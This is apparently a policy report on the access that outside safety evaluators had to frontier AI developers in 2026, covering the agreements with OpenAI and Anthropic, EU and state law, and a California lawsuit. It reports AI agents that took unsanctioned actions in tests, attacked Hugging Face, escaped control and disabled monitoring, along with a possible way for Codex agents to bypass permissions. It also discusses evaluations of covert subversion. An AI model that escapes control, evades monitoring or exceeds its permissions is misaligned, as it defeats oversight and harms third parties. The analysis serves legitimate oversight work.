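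These conditions have drawbacks. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a sealed test may underestimate how much a model could help them. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Live monitoring is also difficult when the whole exercise consists of suspicious behaviour. A small evaluator may be unable to build a monitor that can tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones, and would then need the developer to supply one.

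Excluding outside evaluators altogether would have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI too, but developers would still need to test how well their models can hack. They would have to run those tests in their own environments, as OpenAI was doing when its models reached Hugging Face. Exclusion would also keep out people whose work is unrelated to these incidents, such as those who interview staff, read training records or analyse a model's activations on the developer's machines.

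The testing accidents of 2026 are no reason to refuse the six evaluators who want to examine an unreleased checkpoint if they plan to read its reasoning through an API, without giving it tools or targets. If they plan to run hacking tests on their own network, the developer can reasonably ask for proof that the network is closed and make them wait until they have it.

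## What the access agreements of 2026 allowed and withheld

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow frontier development and, as a first step, to host embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the pledge the same day, promising outsiders "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The AI Evaluator Forum letter of 18 September also cites posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedded evaluators.

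A safety researcher at an AI company can usually ask a colleague a question without a contract, read what other teams write to one another, and follow an odd result into someone else's project, but may still have no access to the weights. An evaluator with employee-like access would have the same freedoms and limits, so the pledge was compatible with quite strict security. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI on 21 September, argues that embedding evaluators allows deeper assessments and puts access under stronger security controls.

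The companies then began to set terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September, and that it wanted time to fix problems before anyone published them. According to Reuters, the companies worried mostly about what evaluators might write, or remember and take to a rival, and weight theft hardly came up in the October negotiations with evaluators.

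### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It also set out protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment it had signed in September. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord but says they fall short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention.

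Several of the assignments concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| Evaluator | Assignment | What OpenAI agreed to open | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months: could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code and training data, reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning, monitoring systems | Only the agreed claims, models and periods |
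| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, test its monitoring again | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, monitoring records | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December: how good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documentation | No published results on internal-only models |
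| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because the firm mainly helps OpenAI debug its training, which makes it closer to a contractor than to an independent judge. Its researchers may well make OpenAI's models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

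In October, METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Within the chosen run, however, METR can set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it learns. This freedom is valuable because evaluators who must fix their tests beforehand tend to find only the failures they already had in mind.

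GovAI had recommended that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's agreements cover alignment well, and METR's second assessment would cover monitoring. None of the four assignments centres on agents' permissions. Yet Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research, during their summer pilot at OpenAI, had found a possible way for the company's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. GovAI also wanted assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's six-week assessment is far from continuous, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader one in early 2027.

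### What the Apollo and Transluce terms say

Apollo and Transluce disclosed a good deal about their access conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain those conditions publicly "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Apollo can suggest which employees to meet.

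| Subject | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding access | OpenAI may cite "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", but may not hide data for being unfavourable | OpenAI decides whether to grant requests beyond the initial access |
| Contact with employees | Employees whom OpenAI selects | Researchers whom OpenAI approves beforehand |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
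| Bar on publication | Information from conversations with employees, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | All results on internal-only models |
| Disclosure of limits | Questions Apollo could not assess, refusals to attest, and the effect of redactions | Requests made, approved and declined, and their effect on the conclusions |

Only one of the three grounds in Apollo's terms concerns security. Technical infeasibility means that OpenAI cannot readily supply the material, and intellectual property is mostly a commercial concern. Apollo can respond usefully to a refusal only if OpenAI says which ground applies. Reading the file on a locked-down machine may remove a security risk, while an infeasible export may need an engineer's help.

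Under the terms for Transluce, OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted report. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if the normal route fails. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace.

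The committee can review requests that managers refuse, which is better than leaving the decision to those managers alone. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the organisation under assessment, and the public would have to trust it without seeing the material it reviewed.

### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. According to thezvi, former OpenAI safety researchers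 also found the conditions unacceptable.

If an OpenAI employee who is not on the company's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report a concealed failure would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge, which may deter her from reporting it.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to meet people who are not on the list, and OpenAI has a process for attesting to what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

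OpenAI is right that the industry has not agreed on a standard, since AEF-1 and the September letter are evaluators' proposals. But that is a weak excuse for missing this pledge, because OpenAI could have measured "employee-like" access against the access its own safety researchers have. A better defence is that a company should try a new arrangement on a small scale before extending it. That would justify a six-week pilot if OpenAI extends the access afterwards.

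The scope of Apollo's pilot was in dispute within weeks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo states four such claims: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Specific claims make requests for access easier to judge. For example, to check the claim about internal use, Apollo needs records of that use but probably does not need to copy any weights.

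EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that a technical employee at OpenAI replied that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next. The two disagree about how much of the training Apollo can examine, but both describe access to only one model. If that is all Apollo gets, it can hardly settle the claim about internal use, because training records cannot show what a model did once staff began using it. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding on the pilot's main questions.

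EconoTimes reports no security reason for this limit. A developer can restrict an evaluation by reading the agreed scope narrowly, without refusing a request on security grounds. A rule that requires reasons only for refusals would cover neither this nor the shortened testing time that SecureBio had with Astra.

### Two days that became six

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack offers some evidence that narrow access can delay outside investigators. According to Reuters, the two METR staff and one Redwood researcher received fuller transcripts only on the last of three visits, by which time the work had grown from a planned two days to six.

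Six days was still a short time for the amount of material in an investigation of how AI agents behave when nobody is watching them closely. Mother Jones quotes the investigators as saying they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often lacked key details, or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. A short visit can therefore limit how many files a team opens and force it to rely on tools it does not fully trust.

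Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI chose two days for security reasons, or that it left out the transcripts deliberately. But the case shows that a limit on access can harm an investigation whatever the reason for it. It also shows why evaluators need a way to ask for more. The investigators could not have requested the missing transcripts in advance, because they only found the gaps by studying the first set. Transluce can make such requests during its pilot, but the pilot lasts only six weeks, so a slow answer could do as much damage as a refusal.

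An access agreement could remedy delays without exposing more files, either by setting a deadline for the developer to answer requests or by extending the evaluation by however long each request took.

### Anthropic's default and its exception

Anthropic announced a different kind of arrangement in October. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR staff were to have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's hardware, office space, internal tools and systems. Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models), which it considered likely to leak.

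The main difference from OpenAI's agreements is that Anthropic's staff should answer an evaluator's questions by default. Suppose an evaluator finds a log entry mentioning a second training run in which the same problem occurred. At Anthropic, she could ask the engineer responsible, who should answer unless the answer is in an excluded category. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, she would first have to find out whether the second run was within the agreed scope and whether the engineer was on the approved list. Both arrangements can protect the most sensitive material, but OpenAI's also requires the evaluator to seek permission for ordinary questions.

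This compares the announced terms, and Anthropic may be less generous in practice. METR did publish an assessment on 5 November of Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors. Outsiders could not have studied that use of AI by testing a public chatbot, because it concerns how a company works. But NPR presents the assessment as an example of what outside evaluators had already achieved, so it is weak evidence about what the new arrangement will produce.

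The exception for architectures has a stronger security case than most of the limits at OpenAI, because a visitor can remember a design idea after leaving. But architecture also matters for safety, because some designs might let a model do more of its reasoning in internal signals that people cannot read, which researchers call neuralese. Evaluators who read the model's written reasoning would then see less of what it was doing. Withholding every fact about architecture could therefore keep them from learning the main reason to distrust the rest of their evidence.

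A narrower exception would probably be enough. Anthropic could tell evaluators whether a model does substantial reasoning that it never writes out, and how much, without explaining how the design achieves this. An evaluator under a strict confidentiality agreement could check the answer against the code. Competitors might still learn from the answer that the approach works, which would help them, but they would learn far less than they would from the design itself.

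### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in October 2026. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. A week before the dismissals, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with that person.

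OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and did not lose their jobs for raising safety concerns. It also referred to a breach of trust that the researchers' own statements had not mentioned. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account, saying they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They believe the stated reason was a pretext for punishing their advocacy. Korbak says the company told him the breach was contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". The three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new architectures that could make systems more capable but harder to understand or control.

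Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, while those still at the company stayed silent. Few of those commenting can have seen the evidence, so their belief reflects OpenAI's reputation more than what happened. The public record does not establish what happened.

If OpenAI's account is right, sensitive information reached someone outside the company, which supports its worry about designs leaking. But employees passed it on, so approving every member of an embedded team would not have prevented the leak. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI used information security as a pretext against people who wanted more outside scrutiny. Critics of precautionary restrictions have had trouble finding an example of such a pretext, and this case would be one. But it would concern dismissals, so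 it would not show that OpenAI refuses evaluators for the same reason.

On either account, an authorised way to discuss architectures with outsiders would have given employees less reason to use private chats and let OpenAI know what they were sharing. The three told the Journal they feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to close a channel to independent oversight. OpenAI signed the four agreements soon afterwards, so it did not end outside assessment. But the people on its approved lists presumably know what happened to their colleagues, and some will be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

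### Theft, or control of the story

One way to tell what a limit protects is to ask what a thief or a hostile state could do with the things it blocks. Company-issued devices, a secure room and the screening of evaluators help guard the weights, which a thief would certainly want. These measures are worth having, given a Financial Times report, carried by EconoTimes in December, that systems at Anthropic and OpenAI were highly vulnerable to nation-state hackers. They also hinder an evaluation relatively little, because the team can still examine the evidence.

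Delaying publication to allow time to fix a flaw is also mainly a security measure, as long as the delay ends once the flaw is fixed.

Security justifies some redactions but not others. OpenAI should be able to remove a working attack from a report, but an embarrassing internal message would be of no use to an attacker. Apollo's terms help by barring OpenAI from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But "confidential information" and Transluce's "non-public information" are very broad categories. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The terms would fit a security purpose better if OpenAI had to say what harm each redacted passage could cause.

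The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend on security grounds. It covers results that could help an adversary, such as a detailed account of a model's skill at writing malware, but also results that could not, such as the share of tests in which a model lied about its work. It also applies to the models for which embedding is most useful. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. OpenAI had already used a less restrictive method earlier in 2026, when it let METR publish conclusions drawn partly from its internal models in the *Frontier Risk Report* after a review for sensitive information.

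A team could examine an unreleased checkpoint under Transluce's terms and still be barred from telling the public what it found. The restriction would presumably lift once OpenAI released the model, but staff might have been using it for months by then. The full report to the board's committee reduces the risk that nobody acts on a serious finding, but it does not help a regulator, a customer or a rival company that is about to make the same mistake.

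Limits on conversations mostly give the company control over what outsiders hear. A spy could get a secret out of a talkative engineer, so some briefing on forbidden subjects makes sense. The requirement to involve OpenAI goes further, because it applies before anyone knows whether the conversation will involve a secret. Evaluators could instead keep a confidential record of these conversations for the board's committee, which would let someone investigate a leak without telling an employee's managers that she had spoken up.

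The attestation rule has a legitimate purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But OpenAI has a conflict of interest when it is asked to confirm an employee's criticism of the company. The rule is tolerable because Apollo can publish a finding it has established independently, and can say when OpenAI has declined to attest.

Whether evaluators should have access to Slack is a harder question than Von Arx suggests. It may contain passwords, customers' data and personnel matters as well as evidence about safety, and an evaluator does not need most of it. OpenAI could give evaluators the channels that deal with training and incidents, or let them search for specific terms and have someone independent filter the results. Withholding all of Slack protects the passwords but also hides what staff said to each other when a model first misbehaved.

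### Why refused requests should be public

Readers of a favourable report need to know what the evaluators could not examine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 models have a serious hidden problem, and that evaluators with full access would detect it in 16 of them, with no false alarms. They would clear the other 84 models, of which 4, or about 5%, have the problem. If the developer refused some important requests and the evaluators detected only 6, they would clear 94 models, of which 14, or about 15%, have the problem.

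The two favourable reports could be worded identically, so a reader who did not know about the refusals would assume a risk of 5% when the real figure was 15%, even though every sentence in the report was true. Refusing access lowers the chance of detection by the same amount whether or not the developer's security concerns are sincere.

Publishing refusals also puts pressure on developers. A developer that turns down a reasonable request can expect people to ask why, and may look harder for a way to grant it. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so OpenAI faced less of that pressure. By December, Apollo could complain publicly about its scope during an evaluation, and outsiders learned of the disagreement while OpenAI still had time to widen the access.

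A count of refusals would be easy to misread. Evaluators could raise it by requesting things they don't need, to make a company look secretive, or lower it by not requesting things they do need, to stay on good terms. A company could also approve thirty trivial requests and refuse the one that mattered. Transluce's promise to explain how each decision affected its conclusions is therefore more useful than a tally. The report would be better still if it included the reason for each refusal and any safer arrangement Transluce had offered.

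Some requests will themselves be sensitive, for instance if they name a secret project or an unrepaired flaw. The evaluators can describe these in general terms, such as "records of one internal training run, refused on security grounds", and give the board's committee the details. An attacker would learn almost nothing from that description. After a few dozen evaluations, these entries would show how often developers cite security, for which materials, and whether they refuse the same request from every evaluator or only some.

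## What current law requires of AI developers

Apollo Research and Transluce can examine OpenAI's models because OpenAI agreed to it. The European Commission can demand access to a model without the developer's consent. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor, but each developer will choose its own. Most other outsiders still need the developer's consent, including the British government's AI Security Institute, which lost early access to some American models in September 2026 after the US government intervened.

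### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can request their documentation and any other information it needs to check that they comply. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

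The Commission can use Article 92 only after its AI Office has consulted the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and only for one of two reasons. Either the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or the office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the most significant part of the power to evaluate.

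The Act does not specify how extensive "appropriate" access may be. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, clarifies much of this. Access may include the weights, the servers that host the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint will "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission could already order employee-level access for its own evaluations when Anthropic and OpenAI promised it to evaluators in September.

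Security affects the terms of access, but neither Article 92 nor the regulation lists it as a ground on which a developer may refuse access. Access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could argue that it need not hand over the weights for a test that works through an API. The Commission must also check experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and can dismiss those who fail to protect secrets.

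A developer can object that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves it. A general worry about outsiders would fall far short of that standard. In judging independence, the Commission considers the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against leniency, but it counts against groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which learned to do this work largely through agreements with developers.

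The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the tests private but removes logs that could provide evidence of a theft. That loss matters little when evaluators send queries through an API, but considerably more when they handle weights. A developer could reasonably ask to keep an alarm for bulk copying.

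Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give it access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer with a serious security objection can therefore raise it, but the Commission, which demanded the access, is the first to judge it.

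In proceedings over a fine, the Commission can require companies to justify their confidentiality claims document by document, and may treat information as not confidential if they fail to do so. If the file contains sensitive documents, perhaps from a rival, a limited number of outside lawyers and technical experts acting for the accused developer can normally read them unredacted, if necessary on the Commission's premises. The Commission may withhold a document from these lawyers and experts only in exceptional circumstances, after weighing the likely harm from disclosure against the developer's right to defend itself. EU law therefore already uses secured access as an alternative to refusal, although these rules exist to protect a developer's defence and do not cover evaluators' inquiries.

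The six evaluators who want to examine an unreleased checkpoint could not invoke these provisions themselves. They could answer a Commission call for experts, but the Commission would still have to open an evaluation of that model. It is also unclear how far Article 92 applies before a developer puts a model on the market. The regulation allows urgent measures to prevent a model from becoming available, so the Commission can evidently act before a release, but the power to block a release is different from the power to inspect a checkpoint.

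### What signatories of the EU code have promised

Outside evaluation in the EU will more often happen under the code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission does not list Meta as a signatory. Developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act, but can do so by other means.

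Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as well as their own staff, will test their models for systemic risks. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, including access to activations, gradients and raw reasoning "as appropriate", and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

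The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

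Neither exception concerns security, but developers could use the second as a security exception. To qualify, evaluators need appropriate information security and must agree to protect commercial secrets. A developer could interpret "appropriate" so strictly that every small non-profit failed, and then report that it had found no qualified evaluators. The main protection is that the developer must justify the absence of outside evaluators in its pre-release report to the AI Office. The AI Office can compare that explanation with those of other developers, some of which will have admitted the same groups.

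When deep access poses a danger, the code usually has signatories keep the access and add protection. Signatories must consider how access might endanger the model and "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations". They can run background checks on evaluators who might be able to read or change unreleased weights. They also commit to limiting how many people can reach those weights without going through a hardened interface. This limit is a fair reason to make evaluators use such an interface, but a poor reason to exclude them.

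The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A signatory that used this exemption would struggle to justify refusing evaluators access to that model on the grounds that they might steal it.

The code restricts surveillance of evaluators more than many access agreements do. Signatories promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A signatory that adopted Hurel and colleagues' proposal to review evaluators' query patterns would therefore need that permission, at least where the review involved the queries themselves.

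The AI Office receives the developer's safety report unredacted, except where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require redactions. Developers may not redact information because it is a trade secret. An American company could redact information that a US national security law forbade it to disclose, but apparently could not do so because of an informal request from the White House.

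The code also gives independent external evaluators a limited safe harbour. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing a model or publishing findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

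This limit is much tighter than the open-ended bar on publishing that Transluce accepted for OpenAI's internal-only models. But the two do not clearly conflict, because the safe harbour is part of the code's rules on monitoring models after release. An academic with an ordinary account may also not count as an "independent external evaluator".

### American states and the White House Accord

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor will assess whether the company complies with the Act and has the internal controls to keep complying.

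The Illinois Act's requirement to hire an auditor gives no evaluator a right to be chosen. Once hired, though, the auditor has a strong formal position. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire therefore could not audit Anthropic, but the stake alone would not stop it from auditing OpenAI.

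McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes the auditor's access as subject to reasonable security protocols. Under that description, a developer could require the auditor to work in a secure room or on a company laptop, but could not refuse to show necessary records. The auditor could presumably report such a refusal as a failure to comply.

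What counts as "reasonably necessary" depends on what the audit must establish, which is narrow. The Act mainly requires a company to have a documented plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. An auditor could probably verify much of that from records and interviews. If the plan required the company to test every model for hidden abilities, the auditor would need proof that the tests took place, but might have no grounds for fine-tuning a checkpoint to repeat them.

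Security concerns most affect what the public learns. DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers can redact the published report to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. State officials also receive the redacted version, and DLA Piper finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the full one. Developers must keep the full report while they deploy the model and for five years afterwards, so an official with some other legal power could still obtain it.

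This is the weakest part of the Illinois law. The company criticised in the report decides what to remove from it, and nobody else routinely compares the redacted version with the original. The attorney general could receive a report with a passage redacted for "cybersecurity" and have no easy way to tell whether it described an unfixed security flaw or an embarrassing failure. In the EU, the AI Office sees a signatory's own safety report before release without commercial redactions. Illinois could do the same without publishing anything dangerous.

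The Act seems unlikely to discourage developers from sharing models. Under an earlier version of the Illinois bill, a company did not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for research or evaluation. Without such a rule, a developer might have refused to give evaluators a checkpoint because sharing it would trigger the duties that come with a release.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted audits in both laws, and describes the requirements in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical apart from audits. SB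 53 allows redactions on the same grounds as the Illinois Act, but it gives outsiders no access, so a developer needs no security exception to keep them out.

Two other California bills deal with auditors but would leave developers to decide whether to give them access. SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Either bill could make auditors more trustworthy and so weaken one reason for refusing them access.

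Outsiders cannot enforce the state laws themselves. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the New York act expressly bars private lawsuits and that in California only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but an outside evaluator who loses access after a harsh report is not an employee, so she probably has no comparable claim.

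At the federal level, the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a promise, not a law, so no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and set up a board committee. A signatory could hire an auditor, restrict the auditor to a handful of documents on security grounds, and face no penalty beyond criticism.

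A binding federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process for the state to accept compliance with federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least substantially equivalent. The Accord would not obviously qualify, because it is an agreement with companies that they are free to ignore.

### Washington's request about Britain's AI Security Institute

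The UK's AI Security Institute tests American models under voluntary arrangements, which the US government interrupted in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two new GPT-6 models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

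The practice may have begun earlier. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, and had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes that decision to the American request. ITPro treats it as a separate, earlier setback, and Bloomberg had reported it without an explanation. Either Washington had already asked in private, or Anthropic made the first decision itself.

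The stated reason was that the United States should check the security of American models before its partners received them. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The institute says it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before public release, which is hard to reconcile with the policy unless the American tests of Astra had finished first.

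The official described a policy but offered no evidence of danger. ITPro and Bloomberg report no allegation that the institute had stolen, leaked or misused anything. The institute's accident in July, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during its tests, would have been a more specific reason for caution, but it would have supported better network controls rather than a rule based on nationality.

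A government can have a legitimate interest in being the first to learn what a model could do in a cyberattack, and a rule about the order of testing is less restrictive than a ban. But if American testers finished the day before a launch, British testers would have too little time to do useful work before the release, even though nobody had formally refused them access.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). LBC credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The block on the September models had lasted about three weeks. It ended through diplomacy, and no court or independent body assessed whether the security justification was sound.

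The institute had little else to rely on, because both its arrangements with developers and the companies' compliance with Washington were voluntary. Developers would be in a harder position if the White House made a similar request about the European Commission. If the Commission demanded access under Article 92, a company that complied with the White House could be fined up to 3% of its turnover.

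### Access through the courts

Litigation can also require a developer to disclose its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026, and on 16 November he sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models "in a flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition, which includes misleading statements about safety.

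According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. The figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and nobody has confirmed that each case was an attack. Still, it is some evidence that an official with legal powers can learn much that an evaluator with a fixed scope might not. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

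If the case proceeds, the state can demand relevant documents and testimony, and OpenAI can ask the judge to protect sensitive material. The judge can limit access to named lawyers and experts, or read a disputed file before deciding whether OpenAI must hand it over. OpenAI would have to explain to someone outside the company why a particular disclosure was dangerous, which it doesn't have to do when it turns down an evaluator.

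Besides documents, the state seeks orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than a penalty of that size. Such an order could include outside monitoring, but the state would have to persuade the judge that it was necessary.

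A lawsuit has serious limits as a way to gain access. It usually begins after something has gone wrong, takes months or years, and gives access only to records relevant to the claims. The state's experts may learn a great deal that they can never publish. Private groups can also sue. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to halt further AI development. They would have to get past the early stages of the case before they could expect to see internal files.

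Lawsuits might also make developers more reluctant to give evaluators access. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta uses OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring as evidence against the company. A cautious company lawyer could conclude that every flaw an outsider documents will end up in a complaint. But secrecy is legally risky too, since Bonta argues that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations.

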